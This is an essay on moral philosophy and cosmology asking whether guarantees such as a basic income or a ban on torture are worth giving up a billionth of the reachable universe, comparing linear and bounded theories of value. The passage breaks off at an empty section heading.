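# Does a Billionth of the Future Matter? Moral Uncertainty, Fanaticism and the Cost of Guaranteed Floors

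## What is a guaranteed floor, and how large is a billionth of the reachable universe?

A guaranteed floor is a minimum condition that a civilisation secures permanently, whatever it later decides about everything else. Examples include a comfortable life for every person now alive, a ban on torture, and a planet that nobody may ever take from the people living on it. The idea appears mostly in writing about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans in almost every field. Researchers who take that prospect seriously expect it to bring enormous wealth and, in time, the means to settle other stars and galaxies. Decisions made around then could determine what happens to nearly everything within reach, and several authors want a floor in place first.

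Suppose a guaranteed floor, such as a guarantee against destitution for eight billion people, used up a billionth of all the resources that a civilisation starting from Earth could ever get hold of. As a proportion, this is like one second in about thirty-two years, and hardly anyone would refuse the guarantee to save so small a share. In absolute terms, it is some twenty galaxies containing around ten trillion stars. They could hold more happy lives than anyone can picture, so giving them up for the comfort of eight billion people seems strange. Whether this loss should count against a floor depends on what makes a future valuable, and on how to choose when one is unsure what that is.

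### The size of the loss

Space is expanding at an accelerating rate, so most of the galaxies astronomers can see are already too far away for anything leaving Earth today to reach, even at the speed of light. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2021) calculates that a signal sent now could eventually reach any galaxy within 16.5 billion light years. This sphere, the reachable universe, contains less than 5% of the galaxies we can observe. Ord estimates that it holds about 20 billion galaxies and between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars.

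A billionth of 20 billion galaxies is 20 galaxies. A billionth of 10²² stars, the middle of Ord's range, is 10¹³, or ten trillion. (The ends of the range give one trillion and a hundred trillion.) Ten trillion stars is more than a thousand for each person now alive. The table compares this with some smaller amounts.

| Amount set aside | Stars | Share of the reachable universe |
|---|---|---|
| The solar system | 1 | 1 in 10²² |
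| One star for each person alive | 8 billion | about 1 in 1.2 trillion |
| One average galaxy | 500 billion | 1 in 20 billion |
| The running example | 10 trillion | 1 in 1 billion |

Giving everyone alive a star of their own would use less than a thousandth of the running example, a billionth of the reachable universe. In resources alone, a floor would therefore have to be very lavish, or cover far more than the present population, to use the full billionth.

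A civilisation could lose a billionth more easily by waiting. The expansion of the universe carries more galaxies out of range each year, and Ord calculates that the reachable volume shrinks by about one part in 5 billion annually, or roughly three galaxies. Setting out five years late therefore loses a billionth. Ord notes that the absolute loss is beyond ordinary comprehension, with thousands of stars passing out of reach every second. For most purposes, though, Ord thinks the proportion is what counts, so a year's delay makes up for the loss if it raises the chance of surviving until launch by one part in 5 billion, or improves what the civilisation achieves in each galaxy by that much. This argument assumes that chances, quality and numbers of galaxies all trade off against one another in proportion. Only some moral views accept that assumption, so the appeal to proportion cannot settle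 the puzzle by itself.

The star counts are less certain than they look. Ord's sphere marks what light could reach, and spacecraft will be slower. A fleet that maintains a tenth of the speed of light would get a tenth as far in every direction and reach only a thousandth of the matter, which would cut the ten trillion stars to ten billion. Ord also warns that the calculation rests on the standard cosmological model, with its accelerating expansion, and that some evidence casts doubt on that model. It is also unclear how much of a galaxy's matter a civilisation could use. These uncertainties affect how many stars a billionth of the reachable universe contains, but they don't change the proportion.

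Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) estimate in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* that the reachable stars could support something like 10³⁵ biological human lives over the remaining lifespan of the universe, or at least 10⁵⁸ human minds running on computers. A billionth of that is 10²⁶ biological lives or 10⁴⁹ digital ones. Even the smaller number is more than ten million billion future people for each person alive today. Bostrom and colleagues start from 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ stars, well below Ord's count, but they have in mind probes moving at some fraction of light speed. At a tenth of light speed, Ord's method gives about 10¹⁹ stars, which is within their range.

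These are estimates of capacity. Nobody knows whether a future civilisation would want to fill the reachable universe with people, or whether a digital mind would have experiences that matter morally. The second uncertainty affects the numbers much more, because the biological and digital estimates differ by a factor of 10²³, which is far larger than any disagreement about the number of stars.

### Setting resources aside, and binding everyone

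Bostrom and colleagues make the general case for cheap floors in the same paper. They start with values that modest spending can almost fully satisfy. Their example is giving everyone $40,000 a year and very good healthcare. Paying for this with 5% of world output would require an economy 50 to 75 times larger than it was in 2017. That is only about six doublings, and they expect superintelligence to make the economy grow far faster than it ever has.

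Bostrom and colleagues argue that once an economy is that rich, whether the powerful give anything at all matters more than whether they give 0.1% or 10%. A planner who cares only slightly about animals will permit factory farming while meat is expensive but abolish it once abolition costs almost nothing, whereas a planner who does not care at all will never abolish it. Bostrom and colleagues conclude that the priority should be to rule out zero. They call this condition "epsilon-magnanimity", after the letter mathematicians use for an arbitrarily small quantity, and describe it as a guaranteed floor well above nothing.

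The argument covers only values that have some support and no direct opponents, so the only objection to them is the resources they use. A basic income fits, since nobody minds other people being fed if it takes nothing from them. A rule about what people may do with their own galaxies might not fit, because some of them may want to do what it forbids. Floors are therefore either carve-outs, which reserve some resources for a purpose and leave the rest alone, or universal rules, which constrain what everyone does everywhere without reserving any resources.

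*Sanctuary for Humans*, a short online essay, proposes the simplest carve-out, which is to reserve the Earth or the solar system for human beings for ever. It argues mainly that the guarantee would improve people's judgement. People who fear that the future has no place for them will resist even good arguments for a stranger future, and their rulers might be too eager to accept bad ones. Promising everyone now alive a permanent home would help them think more clearly about the remaining stars. The essay estimates that this would take up a single star system out of perhaps a septillion (10²⁴). That total is ten times the top of Ord's range, but with Ord's middle figure the share is still only one part in 10²², ten trillion times smaller than in the running example. If the promise improves decisions about everything else even very slightly, it is worth making on almost any view.

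A carve-out does not control what happens outside it. One reader of *Sanctuary for Humans* raised this problem in reply to a related suggestion, that every person should control a share of the universe. The reader pointed out that if one person in a thousand wants something nearly everyone else finds abhorrent, such as torturing copies of a hated politician, that person can do it on their own share. People who object to torture mostly object to it wherever it happens, so no amount of protected land would meet their objection, and they need a universal rule.

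*A nightwatchman on every probe*, published by the research organisation Forethought in August 2026, is the most explicit proposal for enforcing a guaranteed floor. The image comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's nightwatchman state, which only protects people and property. A government on Earth can punish offenders after the fact, but this would not work between galaxies, because news of a crime may take millions of years to arrive and the neighbours would have little reason to act on it. Forethought therefore proposes that every spacecraft leaving the solar system carry a superintelligent enforcer that always remains stronger than the colony it travels with. The enforcer would protect property rights and prevent anyone from creating suffering on an astronomical scale or destroying the universe (physicists cannot yet rule out that some experiment might). No further probe could leave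 the colony without a copy of the enforcer. The colonists would otherwise govern themselves.

A related essay, *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, describes such a system as the centrepiece of a hypothetical treaty between the United States and China to avoid a race to superintelligence.

Some plans mix the two kinds. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, is a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. The project offers it as a recommendation, not a forecast. In the epilogue and a supplement on space, people receive claims on distant resources, and universal rights, including bans on slavery and torture, hold wherever they settle. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, the team took this material out of the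 main story because they worried that auctions of galaxies would put off policymakers in Washington. Owners may sell their claims, so the claims are a starting endowment and not strictly a floor. Somebody who sells early could end up with next to nothing beyond the solar system. The rights are permanent, but according to the supplement, an advanced AI may need a good deal of reflection to decide exactly what the bans cover.

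### What each kind costs

The loss from a carve-out can hardly exceed the value of what it reserves. The loss from a universal rule has no such limit and depends on what the best use of the stars would have been. If the best possible future contains no torture anyway, a ban on torture loses only the effort of enforcing it. But suppose a well-intentioned rule makes the best permitted use of each star 1% worse than the best use without it. That rule reserves no stars, yet it loses ten million times as much value as the running example.

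*Better Futures* (MacAskill 2025), a series of essays written partly with Fin Moorhouse, lists a danger of this kind among the ways a pleasant, liberal future could still lose most of its value. A society might ban the most valuable goods because they seem unnatural or threaten public order, much as nearly every country today bans most recreational drugs, and its inhabitants might not notice that anything was missing.

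The wording of a floor can determine whether the resources it requires grow as settlement spreads. They do not grow for "a secure life for everyone now alive", which covers eight billion people. But "a secure life for every mind that anyone ever creates" applies in each new galaxy and would shape the whole future population, including how many minds there are and how long each lasts.

Forethought suggests that enforcement might delay departure until people have thought properly about the enforcer's design and rules, and perhaps until technology is nearly mature. By Ord's figure, a five-year delay would lose a billionth of the reachable universe, and a century's delay would lose twenty billionths. Forethought also lists as drawbacks the surveillance its scheme requires, which some people would consider a loss of freedom and privacy, and the chance that one flaw in a common design would put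 every colony at risk. The greatest worry is that a code too strict and too hard to amend could block moral progress for ever. Forethought would let legitimate authorities update the rules, and would consider switching the enforcers off once the galaxies have drifted too far apart to affect each other, although it concedes that this would remove the protection against mass suffering. Forethought expects to oppose enforcement if nobody can find strong guarantees that the enforcers would stick to their narrow task.

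A billionth is therefore a low figure for some floors and an absurdly high one for others. It is a useful fixed example because it seems negligible as a share of the universe but enormous when counted in stars.

### Putting numbers on futures

A share of the future's value is harder to define than a share of the stars because it needs a scale, which MacAskill and Moorhouse construct from gambles. They assign 0 to extinction with no morally valuable successor to humanity, and 1 to the best feasible future. That is a future humanity would reach if things went exceptionally well, at the 99.99th percentile of the possibilities, rather than the best that physics allows. Moral views differ on what counts as going well, so each has its own best feasible future.

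We can place any other future between these points by comparing getting that future for certain with a gamble that yields the best feasible future with some probability *p* and extinction otherwise. The gamble is better when *p* is close to 1 and worse when *p* is close to 0. The future's value is the *p* in between at which the two are equally good.

MacAskill and Moorhouse use the term "common-sense utopia" for a just, free and abundant society of happy people, assumed here to stay within the solar system. Someone who thinks this society is exactly as good as a 30% chance of the best feasible future and a 70% chance of extinction gives it the value 0.3. Someone who cares mainly about whether people lead good lives, not how many people there are, might put it above 0.9. Someone who thinks that twice as many happy lives are twice as good will put it barely above 0, since one star's worth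 of people is almost nothing compared with 10²² stars' worth. A future consisting mostly of torment would fall below 0.

On this definition, a future worth 0.4 is worse than a coin toss between the best feasible future and the end of humanity, and many people would hesitate to say that about any society that sounded wonderful. MacAskill and Moorhouse grant that, for this reason, low scores are not intuitively obvious. They also distinguish what is better from what is permissible, so a person can believe the gamble is better and still think it wrong to stake everyone's life on it.

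Not every moral view fits the scale. The method works only where comparisons between prospects (lists of possible outcomes with their probabilities) obey four conditions, which the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern made standard in the 1940s:

- **Completeness:** of any two prospects, one is better or they are equally good.
- **Transitivity:** if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
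- **Continuity:** if A is better than B and B better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- **Independence:** mixing two prospects with the same third one, at the same odds, does not change which of them is better.

Given these assumptions, the comparisons fix the numbers once the two end points are chosen, just as the freezing and boiling points of water fix the Celsius scale. People who think that some futures cannot be compared reject completeness, and on their view there may be no such number.

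The foreclosed fraction of a floor, *f*, is the share of the best achievable value that the floor gives up. If *f* is a billionth, the best future still open has the value 1 − 10⁻⁹. Under the gamble definition, adopting the floor is then exactly as bad, on the view in question, as running a one-in-a-billion risk of extinction on the way to the best feasible future. Some readers may find this risk easier to think about than twenty galaxies, though it is the same quantity.

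A billionth of the stars is also a billionth of the possible value for anyone who thinks that value grows in proportion to resources, but the two shares may differ for someone who believes value has an upper limit.

Real choices seldom offer certainties, so we need to combine the scale with expected value, which is calculated by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. In an example from MacAskill, humanity has an 80% chance of surviving, and the future is worth 0.1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't, so the expected value is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.08. Making survival certain would raise the expected value to 0.1, as would keeping the same risk of extinction but increasing the value of the surviving future from 0.1 to 0.125. Because the calculation treats tiny probabilities like any others, always maximizing expected value can mean preferring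 a tiny chance of an enormous good to a certain modest one, which philosophers call fanaticism.

Probabilities can also describe doubt about morality itself. A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1. Someone might have a credence of 0.6 in the view that only the people who will exist anyway matter, and 0.4 in the view that every additional happy life counts just as much. A floor that protects everyone now alive secures most of what matters on the first view, but is almost entirely a loss on the second. One could average the two verdicts, weighted by credence, in the way that expected value averages over outcomes. But each view's 0 and 1 come from gambles compared within that view alone, so a billionth on one scale may not be the same amount of value as a billionth on the other.

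## Does a billionth matter if value has no upper limit?

Someone who is certain of a single moral view can ignore the problem of comparing scales. On an unbounded linear view, value has no upper limit, and doubling the resources that a civilisation uses well doubles the value of the outcome. Total utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by the sum of everyone's wellbeing, is the standard example. People who hold such a view have the most obvious reason to mind losing ten trillion stars. They will still often accept the loss, because on the same view even a small improvement in the odds of a good future is very valuable.

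### Why value might add up

In *No Easy Eutopia*, the second essay of Forethought's *Better Futures*, Moorhouse and MacAskill explain that large regions are separable only on linear views. This means that if we divide space and time into big parcels, each adds its own amount of value whatever the others contain, so two similar parcels add twice as much as one. The parcels have to be big because a planet or a star system may gain from trade with its neighbours. At the largest scales such gains should level off, and matter is spread fairly evenly through space. On a linear view, a perfect society that filled the Milky Way and went no further would therefore achieve about one 20-billionth of the possible value.

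Beckstead's (2013) doctoral dissertation, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, argues for the same independence between periods of history. Suppose world leaders plan to build a system for deflecting asteroids, mainly for the sake of future generations. Scientists then discover that an earlier civilisation, now out of reach, planted life on Earth, and that its many members led wonderful lives. It would be strange for the leaders to conclude that deflecting asteroids matters much less because the universe has already contained so much happiness. It would be just as strange if the happy civilisations existed today but were unimaginably far away. Beckstead admits that some people think the system would matter a little less after such news. The example is therefore strong evidence against views on which faraway happiness makes a big difference, but weaker evidence for exact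 independence.

To conclude that the far future is overwhelmingly important, Beckstead must also assume that a period with flourishing people in it is better than an empty one, that the date of a benefit does not affect its value, and that an uncertain prospect is worth its expected value. Many economists reject the second assumption because they discount future benefits. Beckstead borrows a reply from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a child being injured by broken glass left in a forest. At a discount rate of 5% a year, a child's injury 10 years from now counts more than a hundred times as much as an identical injury 110 years from now, which is hard to believe.

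Beckstead's periods are periods of time and a guaranteed floor uses up stars, but it would be odd for value to add up across time and not across space. According to special relativity, two civilisations on planets far enough apart may exist at the same time for one observer and one after the other for another moving past at great speed. The value of the universe should not depend on how the observer is moving.

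### Astronomical waste

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated how much is lost on such a view when stars go unused. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies around our own, contains roughly 10¹³ stars, and Bostrom supposes that ten billion people could live around an average one. Each second of delay in settling the supercluster then means more than ten trillion fewer lives, or about 10²⁹ fewer if people could also exist as minds running on computers. A billionth of the reachable universe in the running example is also roughly 10¹³ stars, so on this view a floor that uses it up loses as much value as leaving the entire supercluster empty for ever.

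Non-utilitarians can also count this as a loss. Bostrom allows value to include relationships, noble character or beauty, provided that one person's welfare doesn't count for less because many other happy people exist, and that later welfare doesn't count for less than earlier welfare. Even if diversity is part of what makes a future good, and adding more people brings less and less of it, the waste is still enormous as long as some other significant part of value keeps adding up.

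Bostrom concludes that developing technology quickly matters less than avoiding an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of potential. We would lose only a little through delay but nearly everything in such a catastrophe. Galaxies last for billions of years, so lowering the risk by a single percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years. Ord's later figures make the loss from delay even smaller. It would take about 50 million years for 1% of the reachable universe to slip out of range.

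Bostrom concludes that utilitarians should minimise existential risk. Beckstead thinks this is too narrow, because a lasting change in values or social norms could make the whole future a hundredth or a millionth better or worse without any catastrophe, and such changes may be easier to bring about. A permanent floor that gives up a billionth of the future is a small change of this kind, for the worse. To judge it, someone with a linear view needs an exchange rate between shares of the future and the probability of reaching it.

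### The break-even rule

On a linear view, the fraction *f* that a floor forecloses is its share of the stars. Losing ten trillion stars for certain is therefore exactly as bad as a one-in-a-billion risk of losing all 10²², because the expected loss in both cases is a billionth of the total. With Bostrom's ten billion people per star, that is an expected loss of 10²³ people.

A floor can be worth its cost if it improves the odds. Suppose that the chance of a great future is *p* without the floor and *p′* with it, and that failure is worth roughly nothing. The expected value is *p* without the floor and *p′*(1 − *f*) with it, so the floor is worth having when

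*p′*/*p* > 1/(1 − *f*).

When *f* is small, 1/(1 − *f*) is very nearly 1 + *f*, so the chance has to rise by about *f* × *p* to break even. If a floor takes a billionth of the future and the chance starts at 0.5, a rise of about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ is enough. The table gives the break-even point for other floors, also starting from 0.5.

| Share given up | Chance of a great future needed | Rise needed |
|---|---|---|
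| 1 in 10²² (one star system) | barely above 0.5 | 5 × 10⁻²³ |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.5000000005 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 1% | about 0.505 | about half a percentage point |
| 10% | about 0.556 | about 5.6 percentage points |
| 50% | 1 | 50 percentage points |

No floor can raise the chance of a great future above 1, so a floor that gives up more than a fraction 1 − *p* of the future can never make up for the loss in this way. The worse the outlook, the smaller the rise needed. If the chance of a great future is only 1%, a rise of 10⁻¹¹ makes up for the lost billionth.

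A floor might improve the future without making survival more likely, for example by helping people think more clearly about what to do with the stars. In MacAskill's example, where humanity has an 80% chance of surviving and a surviving future is worth 0.1, a floor that gives up a billionth of the future's value makes up for the loss if it raises the chance of survival by 8 × 10⁻¹⁰, or the average value of a surviving future by 10⁻¹⁰. The average value also has much more room to improve. Making every surviving future as good as possible would add 0.72 to the expected value, 36 times as much as making survival certain.

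Beckstead cites an estimate that the chance of an asteroid about ten kilometres across hitting the Earth in a given century is roughly one in a million. Many scientists blame an asteroid of that size for the extinction of the dinosaurs. The required rise of 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ is about equal to the chance of such a hit in the next eighteen days. Beckstead also thinks that humanity could lower some existential risks by one in a million through better asteroid tracking, bunkers and disease surveillance, which is two thousand times the rise needed to make up for the billionth.

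A floor could plausibly have an effect of this size, for instance by making rival governments slightly less afraid of each other. But it might also lower the odds of a good future, for instance if its enforcement system had a flaw, and a fall of one in two billion would double the expected loss from having the floor. Nobody can measure effects this small. Beckstead discusses the same difficulty for economic growth, which could make extinction more or less likely, and thinks the effects are unlikely to cancel exactly. They probably don't cancel for floors either. If so, a person who holds a linear view should spend almost no time on whether a floor uses up a billionth of the stars, and a great deal on whether it makes a good future more or less likely.

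(Some people regard acting on such minute probabilities as fanatical, even when the sums are correct.)

### A floor with only local benefits

The rule is generous because a better chance of success applies to the whole universe. A floor whose benefits stay in one place is much harder to justify. Suppose a floor uses up a billionth of the reachable universe, and its only benefit is a flourishing society around one star that would otherwise have stayed empty. The gain is one star out of 10²², or 10⁻²² of the total, and the loss is 10⁻⁹. A linear view rejects this floor because it gives up ten trillion (10¹³) flourishing star systems to get one.

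Most people who want a floor would say they want it for the sake of those it protects. On a linear view, this reason carries almost no weight against a billionth of the future, even if the floor protects everyone alive. Someone could accept the linear view of which outcomes are better and still think that governments owe their citizens a guarantee, because bringing about the best outcome is not always permissible.

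### When the best use is far better than the rest

The value lost to a universal rule, such as a minimum standard of life for every mind anywhere, depends on the gap between the best use of a star and the best use the rule permits. Forethought gives reasons to expect a very large gap. It suggests that value per unit of resources has a fat-tailed distribution, in which a few uses are many times better than nearly all the others. Wealth, city sizes, citations of scientific papers and the cost-effectiveness of health programmes in poor countries follow the same pattern.

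Forethought's evidence about experiences is thinner. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love, and Dostoevsky said something similar about the moments before his epileptic seizures. Moorhouse and MacAskill concede that both men were probably exaggerating. They also cite a preliminary survey in which more than half the respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But the survey measured remembered intensity, which may not track value, and human brains are only a small sample of the minds that could exist.

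A simple model shows how large gaps in value between futures could arise. Suppose the value of a future is the product of five independent scores, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The average future has a value of about 0.03. A future better than three-quarters of the others reaches only 0.034, while one in a thousand reaches about 0.48 or more. One low score makes the whole product small, so a civilisation that does well on most things can still end up with little of the possible value. Whether real value multiplies like this is an open question, but Forethought points out that uncertainty about whether the distribution has a fat tail is enough to give the expected distribution one.

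Suppose a rule requires every mind to live for at least a century. Forethought mentions two candidates for the most valuable use of resources: a planet whose civilisation lasts for an epoch, and a brief experience of bliss on a computer the size of a sugar cube. If the first is best, the rule loses no value. If the second is best, the rule forbids the best use of every star in the universe. If the best permitted use is then a tenth as good, *f* is 0.9, and even a rule that guaranteed survival would be worth adopting only if the chance of a great future without it were below one in ten. The people writing the rule would have to know which candidate is best, but philosophers have argued for centuries about whether pleasure is all that makes a life go well.

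A rule can lose most of the expected value by forbidding a use that people probably wouldn't have chosen anyway. Suppose settlers would discover the best use only one time in ten, and would otherwise choose something a hundredth as good. If the best use is worth 1, the expected value is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.109, and more than nine-tenths of it comes from the chance of discovering the best use. A rule that allowed only the ordinary use would reduce the total to 0.01.

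Rules against terrible things are easier to justify. If the worst uses of resources are as bad as the best ones are good, then a ban on torture that takes a billionth of all resources to enforce is worthwhile as long as it keeps at least a billionth of the universe from the worst use. If the worst experiences are more intense than the best, preventing a smaller fraction is enough. On a linear view, a narrow ban on extreme suffering can therefore be worth enforcing even when a broad standard for how everyone must live is not, although both are universal rules.

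### Do proportions matter in themselves?

Many people will feel that a billionth is too small to worry about, however many stars it contains. Beckstead describes two cases that bring out this feeling. In one, humanity has lived on Earth for a billion years, the Sun is about to make the planet uninhabitable, and there is one chance to settle another planet for a further billion years. In the other, our descendants have flourished across much of the galaxy for 100 trillion years, the last stars are going out, and there is one chance to continue for a billion years somewhere else. The extra billion years would be equally good in both cases. Taking the chance still seems far more important in the first, where it doubles the life of civilisation, than in the second, where it adds one part in 100,000.

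Beckstead suspects that people are making a mistake here that they also make in simpler cases. In an experiment by Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues (1997), participants compared two programmes that would each supply enough clean water to save 4,500 refugees from cholera. They preferred the one in a camp of 11,000 to the one in a camp of 250,000. But being in a larger camp doesn't make refugees less worth saving. If that is right, ten trillion stars' worth of people count for as much in a universe of 10²² stars as they would in a much smaller one.

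Beckstead grants that more tests are needed to show that this bias explains the judgement about the last colony. The cases also differ in that the refugees exist and will die without water, whereas the people who might have lived around a foreclosed star will never exist. Someone can agree that each death counts the same, whatever the size of the camp, but deny that failing to create a happy person is a loss.

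One could defend proportions directly by saying that what matters is how much of its potential a civilisation achieves. Beckstead replies that this makes the value of a history depend on options nobody took. Suppose one civilisation could have lasted 100 trillion years or slightly longer, and chose 100 trillion. Another lasted a billion years longer than that, but could have lasted a further 10⁸⁰ years. The first achieved nearly all its potential, while the second achieved almost none. The second may be more of a disappointment, but it contains everything good in the first plus a billion more good years, so it is hard to see how it could be worse.

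The linear view does use proportions, as the break-even rule shows, and so does Ord when weighing a year's delay against a better chance of success. But both sides of Ord's comparison grow with the universe. If there were twice as many galaxies, the delay would lose twice as many and the better chance would be worth twice as much, so the number of galaxies cancels out. It doesn't cancel out when the benefit is a fixed amount, such as comfort for eight billion people, so we can't tell from the small proportion whether the floor is worth what we give up for it.

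*A relatively atheoretical perspective on astronomical waste*, a later essay by Beckstead for the Global Priorities Project, tries not to assume that creating happy people is good. It starts from the principle that giving *N* future people better lives is *N* times as good as giving one future person a better life. Someone can accept this without caring how many people there will be. On such a view, a floor that leaves ten trillion stars empty may lose nothing, but a rule that makes every future life slightly worse causes a loss proportional to the number of lives.

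Readers of the essay questioned whether the principle holds for astronomically large numbers. One pointed out that in ordinary cases we have good reasons to help twice as many people that do not apply in cosmic ones, so our confidence in the principle may come from those reasons and not from the principle itself. Beckstead had no proof that the principle extends that far, but he defended it as the most natural extrapolation from cases where it works well.

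## Does a billionth matter if value has an upper limit?

On a bounded view, no outcome can be worth more than some fixed amount, however many stars a civilisation fills. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from Forethought, compares a guarantee of common-sense utopia with a gamble that has a 0.1% chance of something even better and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction. Intuitively, the guarantee is better, however good the prize. On a linear view, the gamble is better if the prize is the best feasible future, because 0.1% of 10²² stars is vastly more than one star. A limit on value explains why most people prefer the guarantee, and it is also a popular way to avoid fanaticism.

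It is tempting to conclude that anyone who accepts a limit can stop worrying about ten trillion stars. But the loss is negligible only if humanity would be close to the limit without those stars, and that depends on how high the limit is and what it applies to. A simple curve makes this easy to check:

*v*(*x*) = 1 − e^(−*x*/*k*)

Here *x* is the number of star systems that a civilisation uses well, and the limit is 1. *k* sets how quickly the curve flattens. Using *k* star systems gives 63% of the limit, 2*k* gives 86% and 3*k* gives 95%. If value kept growing at its initial rate, *k* star systems would reach the limit, so a large *k* means that the limit is high relative to the value of the first star system.

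The fraction of value lost to a floor is the value that the lost stars would have added, divided by the value that all of humanity's stars could have added. The table shows this fraction for a floor that takes 10¹³ of 10²² stars.

| What the limit applies to | *k*, in star systems | Share of achievable value lost |
|---|---|---|
| The whole universe | 10²⁴ | 0.995 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Humanity's contribution, high limit | 10²² | 0.58 × 10⁻⁹ |
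| Humanity's contribution, limit ten times lower | 10²¹ | 4.5 × 10⁻¹³ |
| Humanity's contribution, limit so low that one star system reaches 0.8 | 0.62 | effectively zero |

### A limit on the value of the whole universe

Moorhouse and MacAskill consider this the most natural kind of bounded view. Tarsney and Thomas (2024), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, estimate that the universe is more than 150 times the size of the part we can reach, because astronomers have not detected the curvature that a smaller universe would show. If life has arisen in many places, about 99% of all civilisations are out of our reach, and their contributions already put the total some way along the curve. Humanity can only move it a little further, and a short stretch of a smooth curve is nearly straight. Giving up a billionth of our stars therefore loses about a billionth of what we could add, just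 as on a linear view.

This argument works only if the curve bends slowly. On the exponential curve, each further *k* stars reduces the value of the next star by the same factor. Other civilisations therefore don't affect the share lost, and only the ratio of our 10²² stars to *k* matters. If *k* were a single star, the share lost would be effectively zero even in a crowded universe. The curve *x*/(*x* + *k*) also has a limit of 1 but flattens more gradually. If other civilisations use 10²⁴ stars well, the share lost on this curve is at least 0.99 × 10⁻⁹ for every *k*. A limit on the value of the whole universe therefore usually amounts to a linear view in practice, but not for every shape of curve, and it is hard to see how we could find evidence of the shape.

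Tarsney and Thomas prove related results for moral theories that do not simply add up welfare. Average utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by average welfare, is the clearest case. Suppose ten billion people have welfare 1, and we can either raise them all to 2 or create a trillion new people with welfare 1.5. On the average view, raising the existing people is better, however many new people we could create.

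Now add a background population *Z*, whose members exist whatever we do and have average welfare *c*. If *X* is the population we can affect, the average over everybody is

*c* + (total welfare of *X* − *c* × size of *X*) / (size of *X* + size of *Z*).

When *Z* is enormous, the denominator hardly changes from one option to another, so the ranking depends only on the numerator. The numerator adds up each person's welfare minus *c*. Ranking options by this sum is critical-level utilitarianism, with *c* as the critical level. If the background is 10²⁰ beings with average welfare 0, creating the trillion people now raises the average about 150 times as much as helping the ten billion. Tarsney and Thomas show that variable-value views, on which the number of people counts for less and less and only up to a limit, converge in the same way.

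The size of the background population matters a great deal. Tarsney and Thomas calculate how much welfare the present generation should give up to reduce the risk of extinction by one in a billion, if survival would mean 10¹⁷ future people on Earth with twice our welfare. With no background population, average utilitarianism supports giving up about two billionths of our welfare. With a background population of 10¹³, it supports giving up four millionths, and with 10²⁰, it supports giving up 2%, the same as critical-level utilitarianism.

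Past animals alone might supply a background of that size. Tarsney and Thomas estimate that at least 6.6 × 10¹⁷ mammals have lived since the dinosaurs died out, and 5 × 10²⁰ vertebrates in the last 500 million years. Weighting mammals by lifespan and number of brain cells would cut the first figure to about 10¹³. But all these numbers are tiny compared with the populations that could fill the reachable universe. For a choice about ten trillion stars, the convergence could be complete only if there were many alien civilisations, and nobody knows whether any exist.

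Convergence does not always lead to total utilitarianism either. If the background population is mostly small animals that die young, its average welfare is probably close to zero or slightly negative, so every happy life we add counts as a gain. But the average could be almost anything if the background is mostly alien civilisations. If those aliens were happier than our descendants would be, then on the average view each star we settled would make things worse, and a floor that left ten trillion stars empty would be an improvement.

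One could count only people within the region our actions can affect. Tarsney and Thomas object that this gives up on making the world as a whole better, and that it puts people with the same values in conflict. In their example, two planners each care about the average welfare of everyone alive from their own time onwards. The earlier planner must create either a neutral life (welfare 0) that ends before the later planner acts, or a slightly bad one (−1) that begins afterwards. The later planner then creates either three people with welfare 5 or one with welfare 6.

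If the earlier planner chooses the neutral life, the later planner ignores it and creates the one person at 6, so the earlier planner sees an average of 3. If the earlier planner chooses the bad life, the later planner creates three people at 5 to dilute it, and the average is 3.5. The earlier planner therefore chooses the bad life, even though both planners would have preferred the neutral life followed by three people at 5 to this outcome.

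### A limit on the difference humanity makes

Many people find it absurd that alien or ancient societies should affect what we ought to do, as Beckstead's asteroid example illustrates. They can apply the upper limit to the difference humanity makes to the universe and ignore how good the rest of the universe is. A billionth of the future may then matter a good deal or not at all.

If *k* is 10²², using every reachable star well achieves 63% of the limit. A floor takes away the last stars to be filled, each worth 37% as much as the first. The average star is worth 63% as much as the first, so losing a billionth of the stars loses 0.58 billionths of the value. Someone who holds this view should think about floors almost exactly as a linear utilitarian does.

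If *k* is 10²¹, the loss falls by a factor of more than a thousand, because humanity would already be within a twenty-thousandth of the limit. The loss also depends on the number of stars, which is uncertain. On a linear view, that number often cancels out. With *k* fixed at 10²², the loss is 0.95 billionths at the bottom of Ord's range (10²¹ stars) and less than a thousandth of a billionth at the top (10²³).

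Most people who like bounded views have a much lower limit in mind. Suppose common-sense utopia around one star achieves 0.8 of the maximum value. Two such star systems achieve 0.96, three achieve 0.992, and thirteen come within a billionth of the limit. Written as a decimal, the value of the last ten trillion stars has about seven thousand billion billion zeros before the first nonzero digit. A civilisation with this view could give up nearly the whole universe and, by its own standards, lose almost no value.

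A low limit also makes floors worthwhile when their benefits are only local. Suppose there is an even chance that humanity will use the universe well and an even chance that it will achieve nothing. A floor guarantees a flourishing solar system in either case but gives up a billionth of the stars. On the low limit, the floor raises expected value from 0.5 to 0.9. With *k* at 10²², it gains less than 10⁻²² and loses about 0.3 × 10⁻⁹, so it is not worthwhile, as on a linear view.

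If the upper limit on value is low, a universal rule that only allows uses a tenth as good as the best also loses almost nothing, because a civilisation can make up the difference by using more stars. MacAskill and Moorhouse call a view "easygoing" if it treats a wide range of futures as nearly as good as the best, and a view with a low limit looks like the standard example. But it is easygoing only as long as nothing terrible happens anywhere.

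### Adding up good and bad

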